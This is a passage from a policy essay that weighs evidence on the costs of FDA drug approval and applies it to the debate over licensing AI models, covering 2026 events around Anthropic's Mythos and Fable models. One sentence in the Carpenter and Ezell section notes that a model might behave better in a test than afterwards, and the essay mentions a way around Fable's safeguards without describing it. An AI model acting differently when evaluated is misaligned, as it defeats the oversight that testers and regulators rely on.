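However, fees don't always speed up approval. Congress introduced them for generic drugs in 2012, and the median approval time then rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015. Mulligan suggests that the 1992 reform worked because manufacturers, patients and the agency all gained from it, while faster generic approval takes money from companies whose patents have expired. Generic approvals did speed up after 2017, when the FDA began prioritizing drugs with few competitors. They averaged 73 a month over the next two years, up from 54.

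Generics are a useful test because doctors already have years of experience with the drug, so keeping a new manufacturer out protects hardly anyone from an ineffective compound. An FDA analysis found that generics sold for 6 percent less than the brand when there was one generic and 48 percent less when there were two. Mulligan estimated that the extra competition between 2012 and 2020 was worth about 1 percent of a drug's revenue before its patent expired, even after subtracting the harm to innovation. His result shows that barriers to entry can be costly in their own right, but it doesn't measure the value of proof that a new compound works.

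Speed is also valuable to drug companies, since reaching the market four months early can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in extra profit, according to research by David Ridley described in Duke Today's *In Drug Development, Speed Matters* (2026). Yet slower review alone seems to prevent few drugs from being developed. In *How Changes to Funding for the NIH … Would Affect the Development of New Drugs* (2025), the Congressional Budget Office predicted that a nine-month increase in review times would cause a one-time delay in approvals and eventually a loss of about one drug a year, or 2 percent. The estimate leaves out the revenue that companies would lose from a shorter period of exclusive sales, so the number of drugs lost might be greater.

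At that rate, the 20 months that the FDA added to its reviews in the 1960s would have cut the number of new drugs by only 4 or 5 percent. The comparison is rough, since drugs took less time to develop then and 20 months was a much larger proportional increase. Still, it suggests that if the 1962 amendments caused most of the decline, they did so mainly through the cost and difficulty of testing. Grabowski and colleagues' figures support this. The time from first research spending to launch grew from about 2.5 years in the mid-1950s to 8 years by 1970, and slower review accounts for less than a third of that increase.

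### What a delay costs

Gieringer tried to measure how many lives are lost when new drugs are delayed. He estimated that new drugs had lowered the yearly American death rate by 33 to 68 per 100,000 people between 1960 and 1977, mostly by treating high blood pressure and preventing strokes. In a population of about 220 million, delaying all of those drugs by one year would have caused roughly 70,000 to 150,000 deaths. He calls his figures best guesses, and no regulator delayed every drug equally. Still, the calculation shows why even a short delay to a widely used, lifesaving drug can do more harm than a long list of known side effects.

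The COVID-19 vaccines offer a more concrete case because the disease they would prevent was known. Mulligan estimated that delaying them by six months would cost the United States about $1 trillion. Deaths alone came to $0.47 trillion, assuming the vaccine would prevent 90 percent of 250,000 deaths, each valued at $2.1 million. When he included lost work, schooling and other activity, the total ranged from $0.7 trillion to $2.1 trillion. He also argues that people waiting for an approved product turn to substitutes that nobody has to prove effective, such as closing schools.

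A pandemic is an extreme case, and this one is better evidence for faster approval than for approval without proof, because the 90 percent figure in Mulligan's calculation depends on clinical trials.

The largest recent estimate comes from Philipson, a former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He wrote in *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation* (June 2026) that cutting one year from the "decade-long approval process" would create about $10 trillion in value, and that cutting up to six years would create as much as $49 trillion. The Daily Signal's *The Trump Administration's Best Healthcare Idea Isn't the One Getting Attention* (2026) gives the range as $4 trillion to $61 trillion.

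Philipson assumes that medical products are worth about 15 times what buyers pay for them. American sales were $676 billion in 2024, and 15 times that is just over $10 trillion. His value for saving one year matches a whole year's benefit from every medical product now in use. Faster approval can't bring forward products that are already on sale, so a gain of that size would arrive only slowly, as new products replaced old ones. The multiple of 15 also applies to a market in which drugs have had to pass efficacy trials, and it might be lower without that requirement.

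Philipson told Fox Business, in *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, that effectiveness trials take up most of the decade needed to bring out a new drug. The FDA now reviews a finished application in about a year or less, so even an instant decision would save no more than that. Saving six years would require much shorter trials or fewer of them. Philipson proposes streamlining them along the lines of Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 federal program that sped up the COVID-19 vaccines.

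### The value of proof

Peltzman counted restrictions on manufacturers' claims as lost information, but an approval rule can also create information. A company has little reason to pay for a trial that might show its drug doesn't work, unless it needs the result to sell the drug. Once a drug is on sale, patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Seidman notes that manufacturers made broader claims and gave fewer warnings in the loosely regulated markets of Latin America than in the United States.

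Approval may also help people trust a new medicine. The Chamber of Commerce takes this view, although it wants a faster FDA. In its article *How FDA Can Speed Drug Innovation Without Cutting Corners*, Delaney (2026) argues that drug development can become far more efficient without giving up "the standards that earn public trust". Mulligan acknowledges that a hasty approval could damage the FDA's reputation and make its later decisions less informative, but he leaves estimating that harm to future research.

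Opponents of the efficacy rule reply that the system already lets doctors judge efficacy for themselves. Philipson points out that once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it for others that the agency has never reviewed. Gieringer would have the FDA warn patients about unproven drugs instead of banning them. In *Changing What We Ask Of The FDA*, Rangan (2026) proposes requiring only a basic safety review for drugs sold privately and keeping the full efficacy review for those that Medicare and Medicaid pay for. The success of the 1992 reforms provides little evidence about how such a system would work, because those reforms still required companies to prove their drugs were effective.

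## How the drug evidence is used in the debate over AI licensing

Critics of drug approval want to loosen a system that has existed since 1938, while the debate over AI is about whether to create one. People have been proposing an "FDA for AI" since 2017, according to the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*. The idea reached Congress in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license companies before they develop AI on a large scale. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, said at the same hearing that he wanted something like the FDA.

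The Trump administration rejected that approach until spring 2026, when the AI company Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said the administration was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug." The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker. In *Leviathan Waking*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes it as a voluntary program of government testing for 30 days before release, with a clause stating that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing.

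Ten days later the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and its commercial version, Fable, after officials heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check which of its users were American, so it had to withdraw both models for everyone. The models came back on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On July 3 Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, said "There will not be an FDA for AI," as PYMNTS reported in *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

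Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known as the "godfather of AI," nonetheless revived the proposal in October when he called for an approval system modeled on the FDA, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he said that a drug company has to do about $1 billion of work to convince the agency before it can sell a drug, and that AI companies should face at least that kind of requirement. Hinton cited the figure to show how thoroughly drug makers test, but an opponent of licensing would cite it to show how much licensing costs.

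### The opponents' argument

Opponents of licensing argue first that a company would have to pay for tests, paperwork and lawyers before it could sell anything. Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* also expects investors to hesitate before backing a company that might not get a license. As a result, opponents argue, some models would come out late and others would never come out. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* adds that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many assessments would be obsolete before they were finished.

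The public would not notice most of these losses. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay with the same authors as the R Street piece, uses the phrase "invisible graveyard" for people who die while the FDA delays effective treatments. The Cato Institute's *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025) makes the same point about "projects, products, and innovations that never materialize." Both apply the ideas of drug lag and drug loss to software.

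Large companies, meanwhile, would gain. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb compliance costs much more easily than startups. The R Street authors suspect that established companies would help write the rules and use them to raise their rivals' costs.

Peltzman's reasoning appears in this debate much more often than his name. The Lyons and R Street essays don't mention him, and neither does Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, which says that delayed approvals kill more people than hasty ones but gives no estimate. Mangu-Ward (2024), in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, offers no drug evidence. No known estimate of the cost of AI licensing draws on Peltzman's figures.

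Some opponents of AI licensing do use drug data. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance notes that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as a decade earlier, although the number of drugs in human testing had risen from about 11,000 to more than 14,000. He blames cautious officials. But approvals could also have stayed flat because more drugs were failing their trials or hadn't finished them yet. And 46 is slightly more than the yearly average before 1962, so the count means little without knowing how much was spent on research.

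The most detailed case concerns beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that the FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. The three-year delay is a plain example of drug lag, but the effect of the later delay is less clear because American doctors could already prescribe propranolol for unapproved uses. The harm to patients after 1968 depends on how many doctors waited for the FDA to approve those uses, and on how many patients needed one of the other beta-blockers that Americans still couldn't buy.

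### Safety and efficacy

Peltzman studied an efficacy rule added to an existing safety review, whereas most AI proposals would introduce a safety review where no mandatory one exists. The closest parallel in drug history is therefore the 1938 act, which introduced the first safety review, and the 60 percent decline Peltzman reported does not measure that act's effects.

The distinction between proving safety and proving effectiveness affects the likely cost, because effectiveness trials take up most of the time a new drug needs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a narrower requirement for AI. Models above a threshold of computing power would undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release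 only on those grounds. A company would not have to prove that its model writes good code or gives good advice.

A regulator might not be able to judge safety separately from efficacy, just as the FDA could not with insulin under the 1938 act. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, so its dangers are hard to judge without considering its usefulness. Some supporters of licensing want it to cover efficacy from the start. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* criticizes AI policy for concentrating on risk and paying too little attention to whether the systems work. If Congress included efficacy, Peltzman's evidence would apply to AI much more directly.

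Proving safety could also be more expensive than proving efficacy, because an efficacy trial has an agreed measure and an end date, and a safety test has neither when a model can do thousands of different things. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* reasonably asks who would define "proven safe" and how long the proof would take. Amodei's list of four risks partly answers this, though someone would still have to decide how much testing is enough for each.

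### Harm to other people

Peltzman used consumer surplus, which is a reasonable starting point for valuing a medicine because the patient gets most of the benefit and bears most of the risk. But the risks that AI licensing is meant to address fall largely on people who never bought the product.

Suppose a million customers each value a new model at $100 more than they pay for it, which gives a consumer surplus of $100 million. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that criminals will use the model for an attack that costs hospitals and banks $20 billion, which gives an expected harm of $200 million. Releasing the model would then leave society $100 million worse off on average. Peltzman's method would count only the consumer surplus, so blocking the model would appear as a $100 million loss.

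The method also leaves out benefits to people who don't use the product themselves. If a model helps a laboratory find a new drug, patients gain even if they have never used AI. Opponents of licensing have such gains in mind when they claim that delaying a model could slow progress across the whole economy. Mulligan's estimate for the COVID-19 vaccines, which included lost work and schooling, would be a better template than Peltzman's yearly sums.

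In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles build a theoretical model in which nobody knows in advance how much an algorithm will harm people outside the transaction. They find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing produces the best outcome by itself. When tests are cheap, however, mandatory testing comes close if developers are also liable for the harm they cause, even if their liability is capped. Lyons also wants to rely heavily on liability, but without mandatory tests.

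### How long a model lasts

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes "from discovery to registration" with AI models, which often last only 10 to 15 months. The drug figure includes all laboratory work and clinical trials, while the AI figure covers only a model's time in use. It makes more sense to compare that time with the length of the regulatory review.

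| Length of review | Share of a 10-month life | Share of a 15-month life |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, as in the June 2026 order | 10% | 7% |
| 12 months, the FDA's current median for standard applications | 120% | 80% |
| 27 months, the FDA's average from 1967 | 270% | 180% |

A company could plan around a 30-day review. With a 27-month review, at least one newer model would normally have replaced an AI product before anyone could buy it. Drugs stay useful for decades, so the FDA's timetable would do far more damage to AI than it does to medicine. Opponents of licensing are right about that, but their argument applies to slow reviews and has little force against a 30-day one.

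The percentages assume that a model becomes obsolete on the same date no matter when it goes on sale. If every competitor had to wait 30 days, each model's successor would also arrive 30 days late. Every model would still have its full 10 to 15 months on the market, but users would get each one a month late. A model would lose some of that time if foreign or freely downloadable rivals escaped the review.

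Users can also keep using the previous model while they wait for a new one to be licensed, so they lose only the improvement. A patient with a fatal disease and no existing treatment has no earlier drug to take while waiting for a new one.

The definition of a release may matter more than the length of the review. A company that needs approval for each major model waits 30 days and pays for one set of tests per model. If the rule covered weekly updates, the company would always have four or five updates waiting and would pay for 52 sets of tests a year.

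The burden of testing also depends on the size of the project. Suppose the tests cost $20 million. For a company that has spent $1 billion developing a model, they add 2 percent to the cost. For a startup that has spent $20 million adapting someone else's model, they double it. Grabowski and colleagues think the 1962 amendments also about doubled the cost of a new drug. A threshold like Amodei's would exempt the startup, as long as it wasn't lowered.

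### What an estimate would require

To do for AI what Peltzman did for drugs, an economist would need to know:

- how many models companies would release without the rule, and what counts as a new model;
- how much cost and delay the rule adds to the testing that companies already do;
- how many releases companies would cancel, and how many they would only postpone;
- how much better each model is than the one its users already have;
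- what the model does for, and to, people who don't use it;
- how often the tests would catch a dangerous model, and whether a rival would soon release a similar one;
- how much development would move abroad;
- how far the rule would reduce competition and raise prices.

Companies could supply the second item from their own records, and data on prices and usage would help with the fourth. The first is harder than it looks because AI has a short history and no agreed unit to count, whereas Peltzman could count new molecules over fifteen years under a stable law. The sixth is probably the hardest because AI has no comparable example to thalidomide, which Peltzman could use to estimate the cost of a disaster in the most speculative part of his study.

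### Where approval fits AI

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has long studied the FDA, takes the idea of an FDA for AI seriously without endorsing it. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) defines approval regulation as the combined power to make a company run experiments on its product and to use the results to decide whether the company may sell it. He writes that the libertarian critics of an FDA for AI "may have it right." He declines to judge whether drug approval is efficient, the question Peltzman set out to answer.

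One reason for the poor fit is that a drug is a particular molecule, whereas other companies can retrain an AI model or build it into new software, and either change may alter its risks. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, also point out that drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for. They have decades of data on liver damage, for example, and can estimate its probability. Testers of AI have to look for harms that nobody has seen yet, and tend to test for the ones they can imagine. Similarly, none of the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis assumed a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than it does afterwards.

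AI also differs from drugs in when approval might be needed. A drug that fails its trials harms nobody if it stays unsold, but thieves can steal an unreleased AI model and run it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval before they train a model. That would be a much larger intervention than a 30-day check at the end, and its costs would be closer to the ones opponents describe.

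Other conditions are more favorable. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and training takes so much computing power that data center operators can notice it. A company that expects to need many approvals also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell say that the required experiments account for more of the cost of approval than the agency's decision does, and the drug record of the 1960s is consistent with this. The cost of an AI licensing system is therefore likely to depend more on which tests it requires than on the deadline.

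Approval works best in an industry with few companies, which is awkward for supporters because opponents fear it will keep the industry that way. Altman told the Senate that a regulator could benefit from having so few companies to watch. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), even the AI Now Institute, which wants AI policy to learn from the FDA, calls the agency a clear example of how "regulatory hurdles hinder competition between firms".

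Supporters can reduce that harm by limiting who needs approval. In *Certified Safe* (2024), Cole Salvador proposes requiring approval only for the largest AI projects, once before large-scale training and again before release. He says the main unsolved problems include keeping the regulatory burden low and screening out safe models early.

Supporters of AI licensing can still criticize the FDA for being slow. Amodei grants that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation. He complains that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he fears that a wave of drugs designed with AI will overwhelm it. He would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Opponents expect licensing to benefit incumbents, and his company is one of them.

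Lyons draws the opposite conclusion from the uncertainty that troubles Carpenter. If developers can't predict their own models' failures, he argues, a government certificate will give people a false sense of security. This is a good objection to certificates, but it makes the drug analogy less useful to his allies. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that AI models "aren't pills" but also relies on the history of drug approval to show the harm that requiring approval for AI would do. The incentive to be too cautious may well carry over from drugs to AI, but the losses need not be the same size.

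Opponents also propose alternatives. Lyons would rely on lawsuits and companies' own judgment, and he cites Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos while a small group of companies used it to repair their software. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), prefers the voluntary testing that most leading developers have already agreed to. Ball would have the government supervise AI companies the way it supervises banks, because their products change constantly, according to *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*.

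One company's restraint is weak evidence of what its competitors would do. Drug makers' record of keeping promises is not encouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies but had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments five years later. A regulator has the most influence over a company before it approves the company's product.

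### Intervention without a licensing law

The events of June 2026 make it doubtful that the alternative to licensing is a market in which companies release what they like, which is the comparison opponents usually make. Fable and Mythos were unavailable for 19 days, or 4 to 6 percent of a 10-to-15-month life, under an administration that had just disclaimed any licensing power. The interruption lasted nearly two-thirds as long as a 30-day review and was more disruptive than a review would have been, because customers were already using Fable.

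Ball blames the lack of settled rules. The FDA can turn down a drug only for reasons the law allows, and it has to explain them in writing and allow appeals. Anthropic had no comparable protection. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that officials made such decisions through "improvised channels" and that Amazon took its concerns about the model to the Treasury secretary. Ball wants Congress to pass a law that binds the government as well as the companies, though he says he isn't asking for an FDA for AI.

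The Cato Institute (2026) sees the same episode as a reason not to create an agency, which it thinks would probably punish companies the government dislikes. Krishnan told the Financial Times that a central agency would put "sand in the gears" of AI progress. A few weeks earlier, his own administration had taken two leading models off the market without such an agency. Amodei's proposal includes safeguards against political favoritism. Whether they would work depends on how officials behave under pressure, and Peltzman's comparison of two drug laws provides little evidence about that.
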